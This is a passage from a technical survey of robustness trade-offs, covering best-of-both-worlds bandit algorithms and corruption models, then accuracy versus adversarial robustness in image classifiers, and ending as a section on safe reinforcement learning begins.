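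This resembles introsort's switch to heapsort, except that introsort loses only time before it switches, while SAO can't recover the payoffs it has missed. SAO's checks must therefore detect an opponent before the loss grows much beyond √T. They must also rarely trigger the switch on random data, even though SAO seldom tries the second option. If the first phase takes 10,000 rounds, SAO tries that option only about 23,000 times in the next 990,000 rounds.

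SAO's regret is at most of order √(KT) (log T)^1.5 log K on hostile data and K(log T)² log K/Δ on random data. The extra logarithms matter in practice because (log T)^1.5 is about 51 when T is a million rounds. Bubeck and Slivkins call the algorithm a theoretical proof of concept.

### What a low regret on random data rules out

Auer and Chiang (2016), in *An algorithm with nearly optimal pseudo-regret for both stochastic and adversarial bandits*, proved that some of the extra cost is unavoidable. They consider a learner that knows T and whose average regret is at most C(log T)^β, with β below 2, on every random problem with two options and a gap of 1/8. For any α below 1 and any positive ε, they prove two things when T is large enough:

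- Some sequence of payoffs, fixed in advance, gives the learner a regret of at least T^α/8 − 4√(T log T) with probability at least 1/(16T^ε) − 2/T².
- An adaptive opponent, who reacts to the learner's choices, can force an expected regret of at least T^(α−ε)/128 − 3√(T log T).

Since α can be close to 1 and ε close to 0, both losses can be far above order √T. The proof starts with a random problem and changes it where the learner is paying least attention:

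1. Option 1 always pays 1/2. Option 2 pays 1 with probability 3/8 and otherwise nothing. To keep its regret low, the learner can try option 2 only about (log T)^β times on average.
2. Divide the rounds into phases, each three times as long as the one before, with T^α rounds in the first. There are about log T phases, so in at least one of them the learner tries option 2 only about (log T)^(β−1) times on average.
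3. From the start of that phase, the opponent raises option 2's chance of paying to 5/8.
4. The probability that the learner fails to notice during the phase shrinks exponentially with the number of trials. Because β − 1 is below 1, that number grows more slowly than log T, so for large T the probability is still at least about T^(−ε).
5. A learner that fails to notice loses about 1/8 per round for the whole phase. The earlier phases, when option 2 was worse, are together at most half as long, so they can't make up for the loss.

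A learner that notices that option 2 has improved may beat both fixed options, because it plays option 1 while that is better and option 2 afterwards. Its regret is then negative, which can offset the rare large losses in the average. An adaptive opponent prevents this by restoring option 2's old payoff as soon as the learner tries that option too often.

A weaker guarantee, on pseudo-regret instead of expected regret, remains possible even against an adaptive opponent. Expected regret compares the learner with the best option in each run, while pseudo-regret compares it in every run with the option that has the best average total. Suppose that in 1% of runs the learner misses the change, plays option 1 throughout and ends 100,000 behind option 2. In the other 99%, the opponent switches back, and the learner ends level with option 1 and 100,000 ahead of option 2. The expected regret is 1%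 of 100,000, or 1,000. Option 1 has the better average total, by 98,000, and the learner matches it in every run, so the pseudo-regret is zero.

Auer and Chiang used this difference to design an algorithm with a pseudo-regret of order log T on random data and √(T log T) on hostile data. It also tests for hostile data, but each test is unreliable, so it may need about log T alarms from an option before it switches. A guarantee on pseudo-regret is enough if only the average over many runs matters and the payoffs don't depend on the learner's earlier choices, since expected regret and pseudo-regret are then equal. It gives much less protection to someone who has one run and can't tolerate a rare large loss.

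### A single rule for both kinds of data

Zimmert and Seldin (2018), in *Tsallis-INF*, removed the remaining logarithmic factor from the pseudo-regret on hostile data, using an algorithm that never tests which kind of data it faces. Let L_i be the estimated total loss of option i before round t, where loss is 1 minus payoff. The algorithm picks option i with probability

w_i = 4/(η(L_i − x))², where η = 2/√t,

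and x is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. It then divides the observed loss by the probability of the option it picked and adds the result to that option's total. The division makes up for the rounds in which it didn't try the option, so the estimate is right on average.

These probabilities maximise −Σw_iL_i + (4/η)Σ√w_i. The first term favours options with low losses. The second, called a regulariser, is larger when the probability is spread more evenly across the options. It comes from a measure of entropy named after the physicist Constantino Tsallis.

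Suppose two options have a gap of 0.1 and the estimated losses are close to their averages. After 10,000 rounds the estimates differ by 1,000, and the rule picks the worse option with a probability of about 0.8%. After a million rounds the probability is about 0.01%. It falls roughly as 1/(Δ²t), and each such choice costs Δ, so the total cost up to round T is about log T/Δ. In reality the estimates fluctuate by about as much as the difference between them, which had defeated earlier attempts at a proof. Zimmert and Seldin avoid the difficulty by working with the regret itself:

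1. A standard analysis shows that, on any data, the pseudo-regret is at most the sum over all rounds of (c/√t)Σ√w_i, where c is a small constant and w_i now stands for its average over runs.
2. With K options, Σ√w_i is at most √K. Since the sum of 1/√t is at most 2√T, the pseudo-regret is at most 2c√(KT). This is the guarantee for hostile data.
3. A more careful version of step 1 leaves the best option out of the sum, at the price of a small extra term, ignored here.
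4. On random data, the pseudo-regret R is also exactly the sum of Δ_iw_i over all rounds and inferior options. Writing R as 2R − R, and using step 3 for 2R and this formula for the R subtracted, gives a bound in which each option contributes 2c√w_i/√t − Δ_iw_i in round t.
5. Whatever w_i is, this contribution is at most c²/(Δ_it). Adding up 1/t over the rounds gives about log T, so the pseudo-regret is of order log T/Δ_i, summed over the inferior options.

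The same inequality gives both guarantees. Hostile data can keep the probabilities spread out, and then the bound in step 2 is the best available. On random data, spreading the probabilities would itself cause regret, and step 4 uses this to rule out the worst case. This doesn't contradict Auer and Chiang's theorem, because Zimmert and Seldin bound pseudo-regret, while the theorem limits high-probability guarantees and expected regret against an adaptive opponent.

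With two options and a million rounds, the theorem guarantees a pseudo-regret of at most about 5,660 on any data, and about 750 on random data with a gap of 0.1. If the gap is 0.01, the formula for random data gives about 6,900, so the general guarantee is better. A refined version of the algorithm has a leading constant within a factor of 2 of the best possible on random data with averages near one half. On such data, protecting against hostile data as well therefore increases long-run pseudo-regret by at most a factor of 2, and nobody has shown whether that increase is necessary. On hostile data, the constant is within a factor of 15 of the best possible.

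The square root in the regulariser matters because it gives settings that do not depend on the unknown gaps. Exp3's exponential weights and logarithmic regularisation correspond to two other regularisers in the same family. For these, Zimmert and Seldin's analysis requires settings that depend on the gaps to reach the right rate on random data, and different settings for hostile data. Their proof for random data assumes that there is only one best option, which is where step 3 is needed. In their experiments, adding more equally good options did no harm. The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) proves both guarantees under the same assumption, with larger constants.

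Zimmert and Seldin also compared their algorithm with others over ten million rounds. On random data, the lowest regret was that of Thompson sampling, which picks each option with the probability that it is the best, given a prior and the results so far. The refined version of Tsallis-INF was close behind, and well ahead of UCB1 and Exp3.

In a second test, all the options became better or worse together from time to time, but the gap between them stayed the same. The regret of UCB1 and Thompson sampling grew almost in proportion to T. Both compare averages from different periods, so an option they tried mostly in bad times looks worse than it is. The regret of Tsallis-INF grew only logarithmically. Such shifts can occur without an opponent, for example when two learners each propose an option and a user chooses between them. Each learner's chance of winning then changes as the other improves.

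### Mostly random data

Real data may be random apart from some errors or fraud. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (2018) introduced a model in which an opponent alters otherwise random payoffs. The amount of corruption, C, is the largest change to any option's payoff in each round, summed over all rounds.

*Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2019) explains that a small amount of corruption can make standard methods discard the best option. Suppose a method drops any option that has looked worse by 0.1 for 5,000 rounds. If the best option is really better by 0.1, an opponent can lower its payoff by 0.2 in each of those rounds, which makes C 1,000. The method then drops the best option and loses 0.1 in each of the remaining 995,000 rounds, almost 100,000 in total.

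The 2019 paper's algorithm limits the regret to order S + KC, where S is the sum of log T/Δ over the inferior options. Zimmert and Seldin's bound is of order S + √(SC), which grows more slowly with C. In the example, their exact formula gives a regret of at most about 2,400, measured with the altered payoffs. With the original payoffs, the regret could be up to 2C larger, so the guarantee is about 4,400, still less than a twentieth of the loss from dropping the best option. The learner doesn't need to know C.

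If the opponent can alter a fixed share of the payoffs, C grows in proportion to T and the bound is no longer logarithmic. Yevgeny Seldin and Aleksandrs Slivkins showed in 2014 that a modified Exp3 can still keep regret of order (log T)³ in this case, provided the corruption at most halves each gap. Zimmert and Seldin left open whether Tsallis-INF can do something similar, and withdrew their earlier proof as incorrect.

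Other researchers have extended the corruption model to options connected in a network, choices between two options, and several cooperating learners. *Cascading Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (2025) applies it to ranked lists, such as search results, where a user reads from the top and clicks on the first attractive item. Fake clicks are one form of corruption in this setting. The paper proves guarantees for its algorithms and tests them in experiments.

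### Favouring one option

A company that tries out new strategies may want an especially low regret if its existing strategy turns out to be the best. *The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits* (Lattimore, 2015) shows that this requires accepting a much higher regret if another strategy is best. Let B₁ and B₂ be the learner's worst-case regret against each of two options over T rounds. On random data with normal noise, a pair is attainable when B₁ × B₂ is at least T, and only then, up to constant factors. For a million rounds, the balanced choice is about 1,000 each, while a regret of 100 against option 1 means a regret of about 10,000 against option 2.

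The regret incurred by testing option 2 explains these figures. To keep the regret against option 2 to at most 10,000 over a million rounds, the learner has to detect when option 2 is better by more than about 0.01 per round. With noise of variance 1, this takes about 1/0.01², or 10,000, trials. If option 2 is worse by 0.01, those trials add 100 to the regret against option 1. To keep that regret to 10, the learner could run only enough trials to detect a difference of 0.1, and its regret against option 2 could reach 100,000.

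The constants are loose. Lattimore's proof shows only that a regret of 100 against option 1 forces a regret of at least 1,250 against option 2, and his algorithm's guarantee is 252 times the value on the frontier. The frontier is therefore a better guide to how the trade-off scales than to the regret in any one application. The trade-off gets worse with more options, because if the regret against one of K options is B, the regret against some other option must be at least of order KT/B.

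If the learner sees every option's payoff in each round, it can favour one option without greatly increasing its regret against the others. It gives each option a prior weight ρ, and its regret against that option after T rounds is of order √(T log(1/ρ)). With two options and a million rounds, equal weights give a regret of about 830 against each, ignoring constants. If option 2 gets a weight of only one in a million, the regret against option 1 falls to about 1 and the regret against option 2 rises to about 3,700. In the bandit problem, a regret that low against option 1 would force the regret against option 2 to grow in proportion to T, because the learner has to choose option 2 to observe its payoff.

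A similar frontier applies to causal bandits, where the learner also sees an intermediate result of each choice, such as a patient's blood pressure after a treatment. If the reward depends on the choice only through this result, evidence about one treatment also applies to others. *Adaptively Exploiting d-Separators with Causal Bandits* (2022) left open how much a learner has to give up to benefit from this condition when it may not hold. *Causal Bandits* (2024) finds that the regret when the condition holds, times the regret when it may fail, must equal the number of choices times the number of rounds, up to logarithmic factors. With 100 treatments, four possible intermediate results and a million rounds, a cautious learner has a regret of about 10,000 whether or not the condition holds. A learner that benefits fully from the condition has a regret of about 2,000 when it holds, but risks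 about 50,000 when it doesn't.

Tsallis-INF avoids such a steep trade-off because it keeps testing every option and needs fewer tests to detect larger gaps between options. A learner that favours one option, or relies on a causal assumption, lowers its regret by leaving other options almost untested.

### Choosing once, after a fixed trial

Sometimes the payoffs during the trial don't matter, and the learner only has to name the best option at the end. Low regret is then a poor goal, because it requires rarely trying inferior options. *Achieving the Pareto Frontier of Regret Minimization and Best Arm Identification* (2021) proves that no algorithm can be optimal for both goals on hostile data.

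Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and colleagues (2018), in *Best of both worlds*, proved that in general no single method can be optimal at identifying the best option on both random and hostile data. On hostile data, an opponent fixes all the payoffs in advance, and the best option is the one with the highest total payoff over the trial. Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and colleagues (2026) corrected errors in the proof of the lower bound and published machine-checked proofs of the main results.

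Choosing uniformly at random throughout the trial is nearly optimal against an opponent. On random data it wastes trials on options that are clearly bad. For each method, the probability of a wrong answer after n trials falls roughly as e^(−n/H), so H indicates how long the trial must be. Let Δ_k be the gap of the k-th best option, and let Δ₁ equal Δ₂. Ignoring constants and logarithms, H on random data is:

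- the largest value of k/Δ_k², for the best methods designed for random data alone;
- the largest value of k/(Δ₁Δ_k), for the best methods that also protect against an opponent;
- K/Δ₁², for uniform choice.

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues calculate these values for several sets of options.

| Options | Random data only | Also protected | Uniform choice |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 good, 19 equally bad | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
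| 15, evenly spaced | 3,200 | 3,200 | 24,000 |
| 2 good, 18 bad | 5,000 | 7,692 | 50,000 |
| 100, gaps growing as √k | 3,200 | 22,627 | 160,000 |

In the first two rows, protection does not increase H. In the last, it multiplies H by seven, though H is still only a seventh of its value for uniform choice. The lower bound comes from a pair of problems that a learner can hardly tell apart:

1. Start with a random problem in which option 1 is the best, and find the rank k for which k/Δ_k is largest. In the last row of the table, this is the 100th option.
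2. Call the first 2Δ₁/Δ_k of the trial the opening. In the last row, it is 28% of the rounds.
3. The learner can't try every option often during the opening. At least one option ranked between k/2 and k gets at most about 2/k of those rounds on average. In the last row, that is about 0.6% of the whole trial. Call this option Z.
4. In the random version of the problem, Z is slightly better than option 1 throughout, so the correct answer is Z.
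5. In the hostile version, Z is as bad as its original rank suggests during the opening and slightly better than option 1 afterwards. The poor opening outweighs the later gains, so the correct answer is option 1.
6. Only the few trials of Z during the opening can distinguish the two versions. A learner that almost never makes a mistake in the random version must therefore often name Z in the hostile one as well.

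If the learner's error in the random version is at most e^(−2048n/H)/64, where H is the value for protected methods, then its error in some hostile version is at least 1/16. This holds only for trials above a certain length. The large constant makes the theorem of little use for a particular trial of moderate size, but the theorem still shows how the necessary length grows with the number of options.

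A learner can still have low regret on the same pair of problems. If it moves to Z after the opening, it earns slightly more in those later rounds than by staying with option 1. It misidentifies the option with the higher total, but this error doesn't increase its regret.

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also give a simple algorithm that nearly reaches the limit. In every round it ranks the options by their estimated totals and picks the r-th with probability proportional to 1/r. With 100 options, the leader gets about 19% of the trials and the last about 0.2%, compared with 1% each under uniform choice. Favouring the leaders from the start makes the estimates for the best options more precise, while every option still gets enough trials to limit what an opponent can hide. The algorithm's H is within a factor of order (log K)² of the limit on random data, and within a factor of order log K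 of the H for uniform choice on hostile data. In simulations on random data only, its error rates broadly followed the pattern in the table.

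## Classifiers since 2018: accuracy on ordinary inputs and under attack

An image classifier can identify a photograph correctly but misclassify it after a change too small for a person to notice. If someone chose the change to cause the error, it is called an adversarial perturbation. This attacker alters the images themselves, unlike the opponent in worst-group training.

Standard accuracy, an average-case measure, is the share of ordinary test inputs that a classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right when an attacker may alter each input in any way within a stated limit. It averages over inputs but takes the worst case around each one. It cannot exceed standard accuracy, because the attacker can leave any input unchanged. For images, the limit is usually a cap, ε, on the change to any one colour value. A cap of 8/255 means that each value, on a scale from 0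 to 255, can change by up to 8.

The usual defence is adversarial training, which repeatedly searches for the permitted change to each training image that most increases the network's loss, then adjusts the network to reduce its loss on the altered images. Tests of robust accuracy use a similar search. Since the search isn't exhaustive, the measured figure is only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and researchers have broken many published defences with better attacks.

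*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) reports accuracy on ordinary and attacked inputs from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Each row of the table uses the same cap on perturbation size for training and testing.

| Cap on the change | Standard accuracy, ordinary training | Standard accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, ordinary training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
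|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2/255 | 92.2% | 89.6% | 1.0% | 69.9% |
| 4/255 | 92.2% | 86.5% | 0.1% | 57.8% |
| 8/255 | 92.2% | 79.6% | 0.0% | 41.9% |

They also trained networks on an equal mixture of ordinary and altered images. At 8/255 this gave a standard accuracy of 84.7% and a robust accuracy of 37.6%. The first 7.5-point drop in standard accuracy therefore came with a 37.6-point gain in robust accuracy, while the next 5.1-point drop came with a gain of only 4.3 points. These scores are now of historical interest, but they show the same diminishing returns as the control and estimation examples.

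Making a classifier more accurate through ordinary training doesn't also make it robust. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and found that the more accurate ones were easier to fool. On its fitted curve, the change needed to fool a classifier with 80% accuracy is about a third as large as the change needed to fool one with 60% accuracy.

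### One reliable feature and many weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues proved that for some data, accuracy on ordinary inputs unavoidably conflicts with accuracy under attack. In a version of their example, the label is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One reliable feature equals the label 95% of the time, and 10,000 weak features are each normally distributed with variance 1 and a mean of 0.03 times the label. A single weak feature predicts the label barely better than chance, but the sign of the average of all 10,000 is right 99.9% of the time.

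An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 moves the mean of the weak features from 0.03 to −0.03, or the reverse. They then look exactly as they would for the opposite label, while the reliable feature, at +1 or −1, hardly changes. Suppose a classifier has a standard accuracy of at least 99%. Its robust accuracy is then at most 19%:

1. On ordinary inputs, the weak features come from the distribution for the true label. The reliable feature contradicts them in the 5% of cases where it is wrong.
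2. Each time the classifier sides with the reliable feature in such a case, it makes an error. It can afford errors on only 1% of inputs, so it can side with the reliable feature in at most a fifth of these cases.
3. Under attack, the weak features always suggest the wrong label, and the reliable feature contradicts them in 95% of cases. The classifier can't tell these inputs from the ones in step 2, so it still sides with the reliable feature at most a fifth of the time. This gives at most 19% correct answers.
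4. In the other 5% of cases, both kinds of feature suggest the wrong label. The classifier could gain here only by going against both, but it would then make many more errors on ordinary inputs, where both are usually right. The limit therefore stays at 19%.

In general, if the reliable feature is right with probability p and the standard accuracy is at least 1 − δ, the robust accuracy is at most δp/(1 − p). With p = 0.95, a classifier that uses only the reliable feature gets 95% on both measures. Each percentage point of standard accuracy above 95% lowers the limit on robust accuracy by 19 points, so a classifier with 96% standard accuracy has a robust accuracy of at most 76%.

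The proof holds for every classifier, however large, even with unlimited training data. But it assumes an attack at least twice as large as the mean of the weak features.

### Exact frontiers

Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, found the whole frontier between accuracy on ordinary inputs and accuracy under attack for two classes with normally distributed features. The classes have different means but the same variance in every direction, and the attacker can move an input by a Euclidean distance of up to ε.

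They proved that for any classifier there is a linear one at least as accurate both on ordinary inputs and under attack. An attack in effect adds a margin of width ε around the region where the classifier makes errors. Among all regions with the same probability under a normal distribution, one with a flat edge gains the least probability from this margin. The designer therefore only has to choose where to put the edge.

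If the two classes are equally common, a decision boundary halfway between the means maximizes both ordinary and robust accuracy, although robust accuracy is still lower. With each mean at distance 1 from the boundary and ε = 0.5, ordinary accuracy is 84% and robust accuracy is 69%.

The conflict appears when one class is more common than the other. Suppose 20% of inputs belong to a class with mean 1 and the rest to a class with mean −1, again with ε = 0.5. The classifier assigns an input to the rare class when it exceeds a threshold, and the accuracies follow from the normal distribution.

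| Threshold | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.69 (best standard accuracy) | 88.8% | 79.2% |
| 1.00 | 88.2% | 80.8% |
| 1.39 (best robust accuracy) | 86.3% | 81.4% |

Moving the threshold to 1.00 recovers most of the robust accuracy and lowers standard accuracy by 0.6 points. Neither figure is broken down by class. Accuracy on ordinary inputs from the rare class falls from 62% in the first row to 35% in the last. A classifier that predicted the common class for every input would also score 80% on both measures, so the best robust classifier is barely better than that.

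Unequal variances can cause a conflict between accuracy on ordinary inputs and accuracy under attack, even when the classes are equally common. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, gives the best robust classifier for this case. Without an attack, the best weight for each independent feature is its mean divided by its variance. With an attack, the best weight is the mean divided by the sum of the variance and a number τ, which is the same for every feature and increases with the size of the attack.

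Suppose one feature has mean 1 and variance 1, and another has mean 0.1 and variance 0.01. The ordinary weights are 1 and 10. Against an attack of size 0.13, τ is 0.1 and the two weights become equal. Standard accuracy falls from 92% to 86%, and robust accuracy rises from 69% to 82%. The second feature resembles the weak features of Tsipras and colleagues because it is informative only when nobody tampers with it.

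### Distances between real images

These theorems concern invented distributions, which photographs may not resemble. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured how far apart images of different classes are. They defined the distance between two images as the largest difference in any one colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Images | Usual attack | Smallest distance between classes |
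|---|---:|---:|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

The last two rows exclude a few noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels. *OCCAM* (2024) later reported that the 200 classes in Tiny ImageNet are well separated.

Yang and colleagues then proved that separation allows perfect accuracy on both ordinary and attacked inputs. If images of different classes are always at least 2r apart, a classifier can assign each input to the nearest class. An attack smaller than r leaves the image less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so the classification doesn't change. In every row of the table, the distance between classes is more than twice the size of the usual attack. Yang and colleagues concluded that the conflict between the two kinds of accuracy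 isn't intrinsic to image classification.

However, the classifier in the proof depends on every possible image of each class, and the measurements cover only a sample. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the measurements don't establish perfect accuracy on the full distribution. A sample from the example with 10,000 weak features would pass the same test, because two inputs with different labels almost certainly differ by more than 3 in at least one feature, which is 50 times the size of the attack. Yet no classifier for that distribution can have both 99% standard accuracy and more than 19% robust accuracy.

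Yang and colleagues point out that the distribution behind that example isn't separated, since a normally distributed feature can take any value. But a finite sample doesn't reveal this. Their measurements do rule out the simpler explanation that images of different classes in these datasets are so close together that an attack can turn one into another.

*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) notes that researchers choose perturbations that people can't see, so a person is already an accurate and robust classifier. But Tsipras and colleagues had already pointed out that people are less accurate than the best networks on some benchmarks. Those networks may owe part of their lead to fragile features that people ignore, and a robust network would have to give up that part.

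### Too few examples

Raghunathan and colleagues showed that robust training can reduce standard accuracy even when the model can represent a perfect classifier. In their simplest example, a model predicts a number from three inputs. The correct output is the sum of the first and third inputs. The only training example has a 1 in the third input and zeros elsewhere. A learner that picks the smallest weights consistent with this example gives the third input a weight of 1 and the others 0.

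Adding an example with a 1 in each of the first two inputs and the correct answer, 1, changes the smallest consistent weights for these inputs to one half each. The first weight is now closer to correct, but the second, which was right before, is now wrong. If the second input has ten times the variance of the first, the expected squared error rises to 2.75 times its previous value, even though the added example is correct. Adversarial training also adds correct examples, which are altered images with their original labels, and can make predictions worse in the same way.

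More data can remove the problem, and the extra data don't need labels. Robust self-training works as follows:

1. Train an ordinary model on the labelled examples.
2. Use it to label a large number of unlabelled examples.
3. Train a robust model on both sets.

For noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabelled data, Raghunathan and colleagues prove that the final model's standard error is no higher than the ordinary model's. The final model's robust error equals its standard error, so an attack does no additional harm. Among the rules that fit the labelled data and don't react to perturbations, the method picks the one whose predictions are closest to the ordinary model's. The true rule is also in this group, so moving to the closest rule can't take the predictions further from the truth, just as moving from a point to the nearest point on a line can't increase the distance to any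 other point on that line.

The method was tested on CIFAR-10 with a cap of 8/255 and 500,000 unlabelled images. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that penalises changes in the network's output when the input changes slightly.

| Training | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary, with unlabelled images | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
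| Adversarial, with unlabelled images | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| TRADES, with unlabelled images | 89.7% | 63.1% |

The unlabelled images improved the robust networks' accuracy both on ordinary inputs and under attack. Adversarial training lowered standard accuracy by 7.9 points without the unlabelled images and by 4.6 points with them. In the linear theorem, by contrast, unlabelled data eliminates this loss.

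The loss in standard accuracy also depends on the type of perturbation. When the attacker could rotate an image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by about a tenth of its size, adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 0.2% to 73.9% and standard accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0%.

Experiments have given different results on how the loss of standard accuracy changes with the amount of labelled data. Raghunathan and colleagues found that it shrinks on CIFAR-10 as the training set grows, and *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) had earlier reported the same. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved standard accuracy when examples were few, especially on MNIST, and reduced it when they were plentiful. Theoretical work by Min and colleagues in 2020 suggests how both results could hold. Against a weak attacker, the loss first grows with the amount of data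 and then shrinks to zero, while against a strong one it persists even with unlimited data.

Robustness can require more data than standard accuracy. In a two-class example by Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues, a single labelled input is enough for high standard accuracy, but the resulting classifier can have low robust accuracy. *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (2020) proves lower bounds on the error for a given number of examples and shows that a simple, efficient method reaches them. These bounds depend mainly on the strength of the signal that remains after the attack, relative to the noise.

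### Small models

A model may also be too simple to be both accurate and robust. In 2019, Preetum Nakkiran constructed a problem in which any linear classifier with standard error close to zero has robust error close to 100%, although a more complex classifier can keep both errors low. Raghunathan and colleagues doubt that this explains the results for deep networks, which are flexible enough to fit even random labels.

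Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, study the opposite extreme, in which the classifier can have any boundary. They compare the region that the best robust classifier assigns to a class with the region that the most accurate ordinary classifier assigns to it. Geometric accuracy is the greatest distance from a point in either region to the other region, within a bounded area. This distance is at most proportional to the attack size ε if the ordinary boundary is smooth, and at most proportional to √ε if it has corners.

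Halving the attack size ε therefore halves the bound for a smooth boundary and lowers it by 29% for a boundary with corners. An earlier bound was proportional to ε^(1/(d+2)) for d features, so with ten features, halving ε lowered it by only about 6%.

A small shift in the boundary reduces standard accuracy even less, because both classes are almost equally likely near the ordinary boundary and either prediction is about as likely to be right. In the earlier example with a rare class, an attack of 0.1 instead of 0.5 moves the best threshold by 0.08 and lowers standard accuracy by only about 0.04 percentage points.

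Morris and colleagues say the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues is about linear classifiers, but its proof covers all classifiers, so greater flexibility can't reconcile the two results. They differ because Morris and colleagues fix the data and consider ever smaller attacks, whereas Tsipras and colleagues consider an attack that is always large enough to reverse the weak features. *Learning Robust Models for Control*, a thesis from the University of California, Riverside, also attributes the conflict to the data rather than the model's complexity.

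Morris and colleagues extend their bounds to finite samples, but the number of examples required grows roughly as 1/ε^(Cd), where ε is the size of the attack, d is the number of features and C is between 1.5 and 3. With ten features, an attack of size 0.1 and C = 2, that is 10²⁰ examples, ignoring constants. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 features, one for each colour value. The theorem shows that a flexible classifier could be robust with little loss of accuracy, but not that anyone could learn such a classifier from a realistic number of photographs.

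### Training methods

Even with enough data and a large enough model, the training method affects robust accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues prove that, in a version of their example, a standard linear method with ordinary training reaches over 99% standard accuracy but under 1% robust accuracy. With adversarial training, the same method uses only the reliable feature, and its standard and robust accuracy are equal.

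Adversarially trained networks can generalise poorly. Yang and colleagues trained one on CIFAR-10 that correctly classified about 93% of its training images under attack but only 44% of new ones. They added dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training to stop it from memorising examples. With dropout, one version of TRADES improved on SVHN from 91.9% to 94.1% in standard accuracy and from 54.4% to 62.4% in robust accuracy. Both figures rose, so the original network can't have been on the frontier of the trade-off between them.

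More recent work concentrates on images that the network only just classifies correctly. Researchers had disagreed about whether training should give these images more weight or less. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) identifies the CIFAR-10 images that the network misclassifies under an attack a tenth of the usual size. Weakening the training attack on these images hardly affected robust accuracy, while weakening it on the other images greatly reduced it. With a suitable attack strength on the borderline images, standard accuracy improved. Full-strength attacks on these images apparently complicate the decision boundary without making the classifier more robust.

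Their method, which aims to harmonise the two accuracies, uses weaker attacks on borderline images and adds a second training goal:

1. Make two versions of an image, for example by cropping it differently.
2. Attack each version and blend the two results.
3. Train the network so that its output for the blend matches the same blend of its outputs for the two unattacked versions.

This encourages the output to change gradually as the input changes, instead of staying constant and then jumping. Wang and colleagues report that their method balances the two accuracies better than four standard methods and 14 more recent ones on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. They still describe the conflict between the two accuracies as limiting the use of adversarial training.

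Their theory supports the second goal less strongly than these tests do. They prove that, for two normally distributed classes with d features, on the order of √d unlabelled examples can close the gap between standard and robust error. The theorem requires new, independent examples, but the method uses no extra data, as is usual, and instead makes altered copies of the training images.

Adversarial training also takes a lot of computation, and developers normally have to repeat it for every task. Kumano studies whether doing it once could be enough. His model is a simplified transformer, the type of network used in language models. It learns each new task from labelled examples in its input without changing its parameters, which researchers call in-context learning. Kumano proves that, with N examples, one set of parameters can come within order 1/N of the lowest possible robust error on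 every task in a family. The examples can be unattacked, provided the network had adversarial training on other tasks from the family. A network with ordinary training can't reach the lowest possible robust error, even with unlimited tasks and examples.

The tasks in the family differ only by a rotation of the features, so the network can learn in advance how much to add to the variances and must infer only the directions from the examples. It needs at least as many layers as there are distinct variances among the informative directions, so at least two in the earlier example with unequal variances. Standard accuracy can still fall with unlimited data, because the best robust weights differ from the best ordinary weights. The attacks are small numerical changes, unlike the reworded requests that safeguards on language models must withstand.

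### Resisting most perturbations

A designer can also ask for less than complete protection. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) draws perturbations at random from the permitted range and counts an input as a failure only if more than a share ρ of them cause an error. With ρ = 1%, the classifier must withstand at least 99% of the perturbations of an input. For a general loss, the method finds the lowest level that the loss exceeds for at most a share ρ of the perturbations of each input, and minimises the average of these levels over inputs. Like Garatti and Campi's method, it ignores a few rare cases because protecting against them can cause most of the loss in performance.

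Robey and colleagues prove that a classifier separating two normally distributed classes can be robust in this sense with almost no loss of standard accuracy when the data have many features. With 10,000 features and perturbations of total size up to 0.5, an attacker can use the whole 0.5 to push an input straight towards the boundary. A random perturbation spreads its effect over all 10,000 directions, so 99% of random perturbations move the input by less than about 0.013 towards or away from the boundary.

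For some families of classifiers, a finite sample is enough to learn an accurate classifier but not one that withstands every perturbation. Robey and colleagues also show that, for some of these families, learning a classifier that withstands all but a share ρ of perturbations takes no more examples than ordinary learning, for any ρ above zero.

In their CIFAR-10 experiments, they counted an image as correct if the classifier withstood 99% of the perturbations within the cap. Their method beat every alternative they tested by six percentage points on this measure. It also took considerably less computation than adversarial training, which searches for the worst perturbation at every step.

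This guarantee is useful against sensor noise or careless handling, which don't aim at the classifier's weak points. It gives little protection from an attacker who can calculate the worst perturbation. Even an attacker who only guesses can defeat it by trying repeatedly. If 1% of the perturbations of an image cause an error, 100 random attempts have a 63% chance of finding at least one.

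## Learning agents since 2001: improving without an irreversible failure

In reinforcement learning, an agent improves by trying actions and observing the rewards. Most of the theory assumes that the agent can recover from any mistake, but a robot that falls off a ledge may not get another attempt. When some mistakes are permanent, the agent needs information from outside its own experience.

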